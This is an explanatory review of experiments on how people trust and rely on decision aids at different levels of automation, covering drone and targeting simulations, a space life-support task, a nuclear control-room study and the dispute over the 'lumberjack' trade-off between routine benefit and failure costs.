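# Trust in and reliance on decision aids at different levels of autonomy

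## Autonomy, trust, reliance and utilitarian choice: what the terms mean and how they are measured

A decision aid is a system that gives a person information, a recommendation or a proposed action for a decision. A program that classifies a photographed mole as benign or malignant is a decision aid, and so is a cockpit alert to shut down an engine. Some aids can also carry out the action themselves. For example, a drone may pick its own landing site and fly there unless the operator objects.

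Most research on decision aids examines whether people take good advice and catch bad advice. A smaller group of experiments, many of them using simulated drone or military missions, examines two other questions. The first is whether people trust an aid more, or follow it more often, when it has more autonomy. The second is whether people who choose the option with the fewest deaths after an aid recommends it do so because of the recommendation. Answering either question requires distinguishing four quantities: how much the aid does by itself, what the person thinks of it, whether the person's choice depends on it, and what the person chooses. It is easy to measure one of these and draw conclusions about another. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, notes that researchers studying decisions made with AI have mostly used measures of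 trust to judge how people use the systems.

### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale of autonomy comes from underwater work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a person controls a remote undersea vehicle, with its manipulators and sensors, when a computer takes over part of the job. Their levels of automation run from a computer that gives no help to one that acts entirely alone. Later papers have reworded the levels, but in outline they are these:

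| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Makes and carries out every decision |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes it or leaves it, and acts |
| 5 | Suggests one option and carries it out on approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Announces an action and carries it out after a set time | Can veto within that time |
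| 7 | Acts, then tells the person | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if its program calls for it | May never hear of it |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Nothing |

Two terms group the levels of the scale more broadly. With a *human in the loop*, the aid advises and nothing happens until the person chooses, which covers levels 2 to 5. With a *human on the loop*, the aid decides and the person can veto, which covers level 6 and arguably level 7 if the person can still undo the machine's action. Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) compared the two arrangements in *Capable but Amoral?*, using drone missions where an expert either advises or decides.

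The step from level 5 to level 6 is the most awkward one on the scale for an experimenter, because it changes the effect of doing nothing. The screen can show the same recommendation at both levels, but a person who hesitates or looks away stops the action at level 5 and lets it through at level 6. The count of "accepted" decisions may therefore rise between the two levels even though nobody thinks any better of the aid.

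The scale also treats autonomy as a single quantity, although a system can be highly automated at one stage of a task and manual at another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. For example, a drone whose camera finds and tracks people by itself, but which recommends nothing and moves only on command, is highly automated in acquiring information and manual in choosing and acting. Another drone might leave the search to its operator but, once the operator has marked a building, choose the approach and fly it. Neither drone is simply more autonomous than the other, so a finding that "more autonomy raised trust" is hard to interpret without knowing at which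 stage the experimenters added it.

Engineers had long given each task either to a person or to a machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined the levels in between, using an experiment with a control task in which conditions kept changing. The hope was that operators who still did part of the work would understand the situation better and cope better when they had to take over again.

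Psychologists who study advice have mostly studied aids on the lower half of the scale. Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, distinguish AI that advises, AI that acts, and an intermediate case in which the AI acts until a human overseer overrides it. They coded 120 articles for their review, which covers only AI that advises and leaves the decision to the person. Conclusions about how people take advice may therefore not carry over to an aid that acts unless somebody stops it.

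### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from John Lee and Katrina See, who in *Trust in Automation* (2004) described it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Tolmeijer and colleagues adopt this definition, as do Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with 223 dermatologists. Because the definition involves uncertainty and vulnerability, a person who can easily check the aid's answer in a second has little need to trust it.

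People can trust an adviser in one respect and distrust it in another. *Capacity trust* is the belief that an adviser is competent, and *moral trust* is the belief that it is sincere and has integrity. Someone might think that a targeting program estimates casualties better than any officer and still doubt that it should have a say in whom to endanger. Tolmeijer and colleagues measured the two kinds of trust with separate parts of a questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. Participants can tick "Does Not Fit" for an item that makes no sense for the adviser, and the score is the average of the remaining items. This is reasonable, but it means that two people's moral-trust scores may be based on different questions.

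Reliance is behaviour, and a person relies on an aid when its output determines what he or she does. Philosophers also distinguish trust from reliance, but they usually reserve trust for persons. As Tolmeijer and colleagues recount, one can rely on either a sprinkler system or a neighbour to water the lawn, but only the neighbour can be trusted in this sense. The experiments use the looser, psychological sense of trust, in which people can trust a machine.

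Trust and reliance can change independently. A doctor may come to think highly of a diagnostic program and still overrule it because she is sure of her own reading of an image. An operator with four seconds and no other data may follow a program he distrusts. Raees and Papangelis also note that people sometimes have to rely on a system they trust little. And if designers move an aid from level 5 to level 6, people may let more of its decisions stand simply because a veto takes effort.

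On average, trust and reliance go together. Baines and colleagues conclude that trust in an adviser makes people use its advice more, whether the adviser is human or artificial. In the dermatologists' data, doctors who were generally readier to trust technology relied more on the AI. Their trust in that particular system accounted for part of this association, although the estimated indirect effect was close to zero (0.024, 95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.042). Trust is therefore some guide to reliance, but a poor substitute for measuring reliance directly.

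Some researchers avoid the problem by calling the behaviour itself "demonstrated trust". That term is a bad choice for the questions here, because if following an aid counts as trusting it, we can't ask whether people follow it because they trust it.

*Calibration* is how closely a person's trust matches the aid's reliability. If an aid is right six times in ten, someone who expects it to be right nearly every time trusts it too much and will probably *over-rely* on it, which means following it when it is wrong. *Under-reliance* means rejecting the aid when it is right.

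Psychologists describe two common ways that people come to over-rely on automation. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and disregard contradictory information from other sources, even when it is correct. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. *Automation complacency* is a failure to keep checking a system because it is usually right. It is most evident when operators have manual work to do at the same time, and it weakens when the system's reliability varies. The two concepts overlap enough that some researchers would merge them.

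Aviation supplies examples of both kinds of error. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert with an instruction to shut down an engine did so, though the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the power to idle. In another, air-traffic controllers used a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When it failed, far fewer of them noticed the conflict than when they handled the traffic manually. The pilot experiment also shows that interviews alone can fail to predict how people will respond to an automated aid.

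### Questionnaires, agreement, switching and weight of advice

A questionnaire is the natural way to measure an attitude such as trust. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included some self-report, most often participants' confidence in their own decisions (eight studies), a standard scale of trust in automation (five) or a rating of perceived trust (four). All 22 also measured behaviour, because the review only included experiments that did.

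The simplest behavioural measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of final decisions that match the aid's output. It requires only a log of choices. The *switch rate* is the share of initial disagreements with the aid in which the participant then adopts its advice. Measuring it requires a two-step design in which the participant decides alone, sees the advice, and decides again.

Where the answer is a number (how many people are in the building?), a researcher can measure how far the person moved. This is the *weight of advice*:

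weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| ÷ |advice − initial estimate|

Someone who first guesses 40, hears 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. Zero means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 that the person adopted it outright. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis prints the fraction upside down, which would give 1.33 here and a division by zero for anybody who did not budge.)

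None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was correct. In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two that do. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched to the aid's answer when they were initially wrong and the aid was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people kept their own answer when they were initially right and the aid was wrong. An ideal user would score 100% on both. Someone who always followed the aid would score 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who never followed it would score the reverse.

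The dermatologists mostly kept their first answers, much like the stubborn expert. Küper and colleagues had them classify 24 sets of images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, in two steps, with correct AI advice on some and incorrect advice on others. In 1,384 cases the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the doctors switched to the right answer in 139 of them (10%). In 569 cases the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the doctors kept their answer in 487 of them (about 86%).

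The doctors gave up a right answer for bad advice in 82 of those 569 cases, about 14%. By these counts, they switched to bad advice slightly more readily than to good advice, which doesn't suggest healthy scepticism. However, a separate test in the same paper found marginally stronger reliance on correct advice, with an effect size of only 0.1. Overall, the advice gained the doctors 139 right answers and lost them 82, a net gain of 57 in 5,352 decisions, which is consistent with the 1% rise in accuracy that the paper reports.

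Even "over-reliance" has no settled formula. Ten of the 22 studies use an older measure that counts every wrong final decision after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had already chosen the wrong option before seeing the advice. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis gives a much narrower measure, which is the share of all initial disagreements in which the person changed a correct first choice to a wrong one because of the advice. A reader who finds a rate of 30% in one paper and 15% in another can't tell which aid misled people more without checking how each paper calculated its rate.

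Two features of these measures cause problems in experiments on autonomy and moral choice. First, 20 of the 22 studies had the person decide before seeing the advice. This design suits an aid that advises, but an aid at level 6 would not normally wait for the person to decide, and forcing it to wait removes much of what makes it different. Second, the measures assume a correct answer. A pathologist can supply one when the task is to diagnose a mole. When the question is whom to rescue, the experimenter has to stipulate one, usually the option with the fewest expected deaths, and "the aid was wrong" then means only that it recommended a different option.

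### A worked example with 100 decisions

Suppose a person faces 100 decisions, each with one right and one wrong option. The aid picks the right option in 80 of them, and the person, working alone, picks it in 70. Suppose also that their errors are unrelated, so the person is equally likely to be wrong whether the aid is right or wrong. Then both are right in 56 cases (0.8 × 0.7 × 100), only the aid is right in 24, only the person is right in 14, and both are wrong in 6.

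The person and the aid therefore agree from the start in 62 cases, and the advice can only matter in the other 38. Here is what different ways of handling those 38 would yield:

| How the person treats the aid | Switches when only the aid is right (of 24) | Stands firm when only the person is right (of 14) | Right decisions | Agreement with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows blindly | 24 | 0 | 80 | 100% |
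| Rejects everything | 0 | 14 | 70 | 62% |
| Tells good advice from bad perfectly | 24 | 14 | 94 | 86% |
| Tells them apart fairly well | 20 | 10 | 86 | 86% |
| Tells them apart badly | 10 | 0 | 66 | 86% |

Where well-calibrated trust comes in this table depends on what the person can find out about single cases. Suppose she correctly believes that the aid is right 80% of the time and she is right 70% of the time, but has no further clue. When the two disagree, the aid is right in 24 cases out of 38, so she should always follow it, which gives her 80 right decisions, the same as the blind follower. If she instead "matched" the aid's reliability by following it in a random four-fifths of the disagreements, she would make only 78 right decisions (56 + 19.2 + 2.8). She can do better than the aid alone only if she has some sign of when it fails, such as a blurred image or a kind of target that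 it often misreads. Calibrating her trust case by case could then take her to 86 or, at the limit, 94.

The limit depends on how the person's errors are assumed to overlap with the aid's. With perfect discrimination, the total would be 80 if the person is right only where the aid is also right, and 100 if the two never fail together.

The agreement column can be misleading. Three of these people agree with the aid in 86% of their decisions and have the same switch rate, 24 out of 38, but one of them makes 94 right decisions and another makes 66.

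Agreement with an aid is even weaker evidence of reliance when a study doesn't measure what people would have chosen without it. If participants choose the recommended option in 84% of decisions, and a similar group without the aid also chooses it in 84%, the agreement is no evidence of reliance. A few participants might still have switched in each direction and cancelled out, but the totals give no reason to think so. If the group without the aid had chosen that option in 60% of decisions, the other 24 percentage points could reasonably be attributed to the aid. Interpreting a high rate of agreement therefore requires either a comparison group without the aid or a first choice recorded before the advice.

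### Three meanings of "utilitarian choice"

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare taken together. In experiments on decision aids, researchers use "utilitarian" more loosely, to describe three different things.

In one sense, a utilitarian choice is the one that minimises expected losses in a numerical task. Tolmeijer and colleagues give an example in which a drone can carry gas masks to only one of several places after an explosion at a chemical factory. One place offers an 83% chance of saving 34 people, another a 51% chance of saving 87, and another a 48% chance of saving 92. The expected numbers saved are 28.2, 44.4 and 44.2, so the best choice is the place with 87 people, but the margin is only 0.2 lives and hardly anyone could see it at a glance. In a companion scenario, the participant shoots down a terrorist's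 drone and the same figures are used for the chances of killing bystanders, so the best choice is the place with 34 people. "Utilitarian" has this numerical sense in most military and drone simulations, including one in which cadets choose a target with three levels of assistance.

Another is sacrificing a few people to save many, even though this breaks a moral rule. In the standard case, the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The arithmetic is trivial, but people disagree about the case because the option with fewer deaths requires them to kill someone.

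Tolmeijer and colleagues call their scenarios a more realistic version of the trolley problem because real decisions involve probabilities. The probabilities do add realism, but they also give participants calculations to do, and the scenarios largely lack the trolley problem's conflict with a moral rule. In the shooting scenario, participants must choose one of three options, all of which may kill bystanders, and no option lets them refuse to kill.

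"Utilitarian" also describes people who endorse utilitarian principles. Researchers measure this endorsement with a questionnaire about general moral beliefs. Tolmeijer and colleagues used such a scale as a control measure, along with one for risk preference, because participants' moral views predate the experiment.

These three can easily differ within one person. Someone who believes that killing is always wrong can still send the gas masks where they save the most people, and a convinced utilitarian can send them to the wrong place because of a multiplication error.

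So participants can shift towards the "utilitarian" option in a numerical task without changing their moral views or concluding that it is permissible to kill one person to save five. A participant who wants to save as many people as possible might first pick the place with 92 people, then switch to the place with 87 when the aid recommends it. His aim is the same, but the aid has done the multiplication for him. A participant who first chose the 83% chance of saving 34 people is harder to interpret, because she may have understood the numbers and preferred to be fairly sure of saving somebody. If she switches, she may have corrected a calculation, accepted more risk or deferred to the aid, and we cannot tell which from her choice alone.

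If an aid always recommends the option with the fewest expected deaths, following the aid and choosing the utilitarian option are the same act. An analysis that finds that following the aid explains the utilitarian choices has then correlated a variable with itself. To separate the two, a researcher needs a group that decides without the aid, or some missions in which the aid recommends an option with more expected deaths. People who still follow the aid in those missions are relying on it, but if they choose the option with the fewest expected deaths whatever the aid recommends, something other than reliance explains their choices.

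## Aids that inform and aids that decide: a targeting experiment and the dispute over its generality

A program that miscalculates the distance between an enemy unit and a headquarters could display the wrong distance in a list, or use it to pick a target and display only the target. The same error may affect the person reading the screen differently in each case. *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) compared these two kinds of help, and a later experiment with military cadets cited it.

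In a "sensor to shooter" simulation, eighteen participants chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy target, either unaided or with one of two kinds of aid. *Information automation* organised the relevant data and left the choice open. *Decision automation* had three levels, the highest of which recommended a specific engagement. The aid was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. The researchers measured accuracy, decision times and performance on a secondary task, and participants rated their workload, trust and self-confidence. The experiment therefore varied autonomy and measured trust and, indirectly, reliance. It involved no moral choice, because the rules of the task fixed the right answer.

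When the aid was right, participants decided faster than they did unaided. According to the summary in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), every type of aid improved accuracy when it was right and reduced it when it was wrong, and wrong advice did the most harm when the aid recommended a specific choice. In the 80% reliability condition, errors in decision automation reduced accuracy more than errors in information automation, whereas in the 60% condition both kinds of error reduced accuracy. The 60% result is a little odd, because people have more reason to check an aid that fails two times in five.

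### Why a ready-made choice might cost more

An operator with three units and three possible targets has nine pairings to consider. An information aid lists the distance for each. She still has to compare them, and while doing so she may notice that one distance looks wrong for that part of the map. Even if she doesn't notice, the wrong distance may belong to a pairing she would have rejected anyway.

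A decision aid shows its user the pairing it ranks best, and she can accept it without comparing anything. To check it, she has to look up the other eight pairings, which is the work the aid was supposed to save her. If the aid has been right for the last twenty decisions, checking has gained her nothing, and she will probably do less of it. When the aid errs, she then has no judgement of her own to compare with its recommendation.

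Pilots showed a similar pattern in a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues describe. One aid showed whether ice had formed on the wings or on the tailplane, and another also recommended how to respond. Both aids increased the number of correct responses when they were accurate. When the aids were inaccurate, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. Their performance fell further with the aid that recommended an action.

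Accuracy scores alone can't show that people stopped examining the raw data. For that, researchers need to know what people looked at.

### Opening the data without taking it in

Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and repair its faults. One group of 14 worked unaided, while the other three groups had an aid that diagnosed each fault. For one of these three groups the aid did nothing more, for another it also listed the necessary repair steps, and for the last it carried out those steps once the participant approved. The readings needed to check a diagnosis stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, and the computer logged which ones each person opened.

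The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one. The researchers had told participants that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it, but 18 of the 42 people with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 unaided participants misdiagnosed the same fault. In groups of 14, six people followed the wrong diagnosis at the lowest degree of automation, seven at the middle degree and five at the highest. These differences are not significant, but the groups were too small to reliably detect anything less than a very large effect.

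This doesn't necessarily contradict the targeting experiment. All three aids in the life-support task made the diagnosis, which turned out to be wrong, and they differed only in what they did afterwards. Rovira and colleagues' information automation left the critical judgement to the person. A plausible reading of both experiments is that people risk following a wrong judgement once an aid makes it for them, and that automating the later steps adds little to that risk.

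The click logs also complicate the explanation. Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every necessary reading and 7 had skipped some. The people who caught the error spent longer on each reading than usual, as if they had noticed that something did not fit. Those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right.

Manzey and colleagues suspected that people were looking at the readings without taking them in, so they ran a follow-up with 88 students. This time they stopped the simulation immediately after participants responded to the wrong diagnosis and asked them what they had seen. Of the eleven people who followed the diagnosis, six had not checked all the necessary readings. Another four had opened them all but could not report them correctly, and three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the flow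 was much lower. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

So an instruction to "check the data", or even a record that somebody did, is weak protection, because the person may check only as a formality after she has already accepted the aid's recommendation.

More autonomy did affect how people checked. The group whose aid carried out the repairs settled on a diagnosis in 20.9 seconds on average, against about 28 seconds in the other aided groups, although the diagnoses were the same. For the most complicated faults, this group also skipped more of the necessary checks, especially those that required doing something to the system rather than reading a value. Whether autonomy appears to increase reliance therefore depends on the measure, since the groups differed in checking but not in errors after wrong advice.

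The same data give a rough idea of how reliable such an aid must be to be worth having. Unaided participants diagnosed about 91% of faults correctly during the blocks in which the others had help, and aided participants about 100%, so a correct diagnosis from the aid was worth roughly 9 percentage points. On the fault that the aid got wrong, 93% of unaided participants were right, against at most 57% of aided participants, a loss of about 36 points. If the aid is right with probability *r*, gains and losses balance when

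9 × *r* = 36 × (1 − *r*), which gives *r* = 0.8.

The actual aid was right 18 times out of 19, so it raised average accuracy despite its failure. This calculation assumes that people would check an 80% reliable aid no more carefully than a 95% reliable one, and that every error is equally bad. Neither assumption is likely to hold in a real control room, where one missed fault can outweigh many quick repairs.

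All of these aids left the final decision to a person. An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which used essentially the same simulation, included an aid that acted unless the participant vetoed it. People with that aid spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses than people whose aid only recommended actions, and they coped better after it broke down. However, the extra checking may have come from the fixed waiting period before the aid acted, which gave participants time to check, rather than from the veto itself. Manzey and colleagues note that strong practice effects also make the comparison harder to interpret.

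### Eighteen experiments pooled

Researchers dispute whether any of this amounts to a general rule. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a rule that three of them had tested with Huiyang Li in a 2014 meta-analysis. "DOA" is the degree of automation, which rises when a system does more at one stage of a task or takes on a later stage. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) explains the "lumberjack effect" with the motto "The higher the tree, the harder it falls". Under this rule, more automation should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but make matters worse when it fails.

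One reason to expect the fall is the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*. A person who supervises a system rather than doing the task tends to lose *situation awareness*, an up-to-date understanding of what is going on, and may get out of practice, so she is less prepared to take over if the system breaks down. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris had people use an expert system for a planning task and then took it away. Participants made decisions more slowly than before, and those whose system had most resembled the life-support aid that acted on approval were affected most.

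The meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome. They then calculated Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (the same order), and averaged it across experiments.

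| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Mean τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the aid works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the aid breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Secondary task while the aid works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Secondary task after the aid breaks down | 3 | 0 |
| Workload as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine work is the best supported of these results. The fall in manual performance after a breakdown is significant (p = 0.03), and the loss of situation awareness is barely significant. The paper reports p = 0.056 for workload, but its test statistic (t = −1.28 with 12 experiments) corresponds to a one-sided p of about 0.11, so the evidence that more automation reduces workload is weaker than reported.

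These averages measure how consistently outcomes moved in one direction, not how far they moved. The researchers treated any non-significant difference as a tie. An experiment with two conditions therefore gets a τ of 1 for a single significant difference, whether of a tenth of a second or a minute, and a τ of 0 for a large difference that was not significant because the sample was small.

The most influential claim in the meta-analysis concerns the boundary between aids that support only the analysis of information and aids that also support the choice of action. The trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments that compared aids across this boundary, with a τ of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. One of the six is the targeting experiment by Rovira and colleagues, who were interested in the same boundary.

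However, the figure of −0.90 is based on limited evidence. Judging from the scores for individual experiments, only two of the six measured manual performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin. One was the life-support experiment with 56 students. Between the first block and the last, manual control improved in the group whose aid only diagnosed faults and in the group whose aid also listed the repair steps, but it got slightly worse in the group whose aid carried out the repairs. The drop thus appeared between recommending an action and performing it, one stage later than the supposed boundary.

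The meta-analysis also leaves out the main finding of the targeting experiment. In the pooled results, "failure" means that the aid stopped working and people had to manage without it, whereas Rovira and colleagues studied an aid that kept working and gave wrong advice. Their experiment supplied scores for routine performance, the secondary task and workload, but none for failure or situation awareness. The icing experiment supplied a score only for routine performance. The pooled figures are therefore decent evidence that people struggle more when they lose a highly automated aid, but weak evidence that they follow its mistakes more often.

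### A nuclear control room

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the rule's predictions with professional operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. Crews used a computerised system to help run test procedures on the plant's pressure-relief system. They worked either manually or with one of three degrees of automation, and at some point a valve failed to close.

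The degree of automation had no significant effect on how well crews dealt with the valve. Crews scored higher on situation awareness with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most serious is that only the valve failed, while the aid went on helping the operators. We would not expect a working aid to make a fault in the plant harder to manage, and it might well make it easier. This objection seems right, and it limits the study to the conclusion that heavily automated assistance did not visibly impair experts when something other than the assistance went wrong. That is still worth knowing, because a common worry is that automation makes operators passive towards the whole plant.

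The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not have shown a trade-off between routine work and failures. It had only eight crews in each order of conditions, and it reported no calculation of whether that was enough to detect a meaningful difference. A non-significant result from a small study is weak evidence of no effect. For this reason, one later commentator recommended Bayesian statistics, which can express how strongly data favour the absence of an effect.

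Jamieson and Skraaning measured situation awareness by whether crews knew which readings mattered in a given state of the plant. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They also complain that Jamieson and Skraaning played down the operators' own ratings, which indicated more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. The ratings deserve some weight, but less than Wickens and colleagues give them. The operators may have sensed a real loss that the performance measures missed, or they may have shared the common belief that automation makes people passive.

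In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning accused their critics of misrepresenting the study, answered the five points, and kept their sceptical conclusion. Part of the disagreement is broader than this experiment. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from laboratory data. They prefer to derive design principles from observations in complex settings. Their argument is a reasonable warning against applying a mean τ to a power station, but it also makes it hard to generalise from one pressure-relief system to another plant.

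Professional experience does not seem to make people immune to bad automation in general. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed evidence of complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (2007), Rovira and Parasuraman found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than without it, but that their performance dropped significantly when the automation was imperfect. The study leaves open whether an aid's errors harm experts' performance more when the aid has more autonomy, though the icing experiment suggests that they do for pilots.

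Research on driving suggests that attention is the link. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, reports that situation awareness is worse than in manual driving when drivers turn to other tasks. A driver using adaptive cruise control still has to watch the road, whereas a highly automated car lets the driver look away. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a meta-analysis, starts from conflicting findings on whether partial automation changes the driver's workload at all, so the field has hardly settled on a simple rule.

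### Trust that recovers and checking that does not relax

None of the six outcomes in the meta-analysis is trust. Researchers often explain errors after wrong advice by saying that people trusted the automation too much, but these errors are at best evidence of reliance.

The follow-up by Manzey and colleagues is more informative because they repeatedly asked 44 of the 88 participants to rate their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. Half of them saw the aid fail at the very beginning, and the other half saw no failure until the end, after 20 correct diagnoses. In the late-failure group, trust rose over the first three blocks and then fell sharply when the aid failed. In the early-failure group, trust dropped at once and took many correct diagnoses to recover.

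As their trust recovered, participants who had seen the early failure still opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% in the other group. Across all 88 participants, 2 of the 44 who had seen an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. One early failure seems to have taught people to keep checking even after their trust returned.

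A long run of good advice didn't increase errors either. Of the participants with no early failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after twenty. The difference is not significant, but it is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if each correct answer made people trust the aid more and therefore check it less.

All 88 participants used the same aid, which carried out repairs after approval. The trust ratings therefore show how trust responds to an aid's record, but not whether people would have trusted this aid more or less if it had only made the diagnosis.

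## Drone teammates at four levels of autonomy

In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) studied trust in a simulated reconnaissance mission where each participant worked with four drones at four levels of autonomy in turn. They measured trust with a questionnaire and gathered some indirect evidence of reliance. The task involved no moral choice.

One screen showed live camera views from the drones, and the other showed a map and a list of the targets the drones had photographed. Participants had to make sure that each target was correctly labeled as friendly, enemy or neutral, and then choose the one enemy-free route for a supply convoy. The drones photographed 24 targets in each five-minute mission, or one every 12.5 seconds on average.

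The drones flew and found targets by themselves in all four conditions. Only the labelling changed:

| Condition | What the drones did with a photographed target | What the participant had to do | Level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing more | Choose a label and confirm it | 1 |
| Advice | Suggested a label | Choose a label and confirm it | 4 |
| Consent | Selected a label in the menu | Confirm or change it | 5 |
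| Veto | Labelled the target and filed it as solved | Nothing, unless she wanted to change the label | 7 |

The name "veto" is slightly misleading, because the drones' labels took effect at once and participants could only correct them afterwards.

Each mission contained 26 targets. The drones missed two of them and mislabelled two of the other 24, so they were about 92% reliable at both finding and labelling targets. The researchers told participants to expect about 90%.

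Forty-nine people completed the experiment, and the researchers analysed data from 41 of them. Their average age was 24, and more than half had never flown a drone. Everyone worked in all four conditions, in rotating order, so the analysis compares each person's results across conditions.

### Better scores at the higher levels

| Condition | Targets correctly identified | Workload (NASA-TLX questionnaire) | Stress (distress questionnaire) | Wrong routes, out of 41 | Rated effectiveness, 1 to 5 |
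|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 10.1 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 60.8 | 10.6 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Consent | 89.1% | 54.0 | 7.4 | 1 | 4.1 |
| Veto | 88.5% | 52.6 | 8.0 | 2 | 3.7 |

The level of autonomy significantly affected performance (F(2.41, 89.15) = 5.59, p = 0.003, η² = 0.13), workload (F(3, 111) = 5.08, p = 0.002, η² = 0.12) and stress (F(3, 111) = 9.79, p < 0.001, η² = 0.21). Here η² is roughly the share of the variation within people that the level of autonomy accounts for. On all three measures, consent and veto were each significantly better than manual and advice. The differences between manual and advice, and between consent and veto, were not significant. The numbers in brackets after F imply that this analysis included only 38 people, a discrepancy that the paper doesn't explain.

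The table supports the headline result, but the gain in performance doesn't mean that people made better decisions alongside more autonomous drones. Without any human help, the drones would have labelled 22 of the 26 targets correctly, or 84.6%. If the performance score counts all 26 targets, a participant who did nothing during the veto mission would have scored slightly more than the average participant who labelled everything by hand. The average score under veto corresponds to about 23 targets, so people's supervision added roughly one. More autonomy still helped, because the drones took over work that they did about as well as people.

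Advice barely improved performance, and participants rated it significantly less effective than no advice at all (p = 0.03). One participant said it "still feels like manual" because she had to check every picture anyway.

Veto looks worse when judged by how participants handled the drones' mistakes. They left wrong labels uncorrected more often as autonomy increased, and most often under veto. Of the targets the drones missed, participants found more under advice and consent than under manual, and fewest under veto. Rebensky and colleagues suspect complacency and recommend consent, which they describe as the best condition for correcting labels, finding missed targets and choosing routes. Their results don't quite fit that description. There were no wrong routes under advice and one under consent, and if uncorrected labels rose with autonomy, participants must also have corrected wrong labels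 more often under advice than under consent.

The paper reports no significance tests for these errors. For routes, even the largest difference, four errors in the manual condition and none in the advice condition, is not significant on an exact test for paired data (p = 0.125). The study therefore gives some support to the worry that people let through the mistakes of a more autonomous aid, but less than the earlier experiments on decision aids that were wrong.

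### No significant difference in trust

After each mission, participants used a ten-point scale to rate the drones' competence, predictability, dependability, responsibility and reliability, as well as their own faith in the drones. Average trust was slightly higher under veto than under advice or consent, but the level of autonomy had no significant effect on it (F(3, 120) = 1.34, p = 0.262, η² = 0.033). In their drone missions, Tolmeijer and colleagues also found no effect of autonomy on trust.

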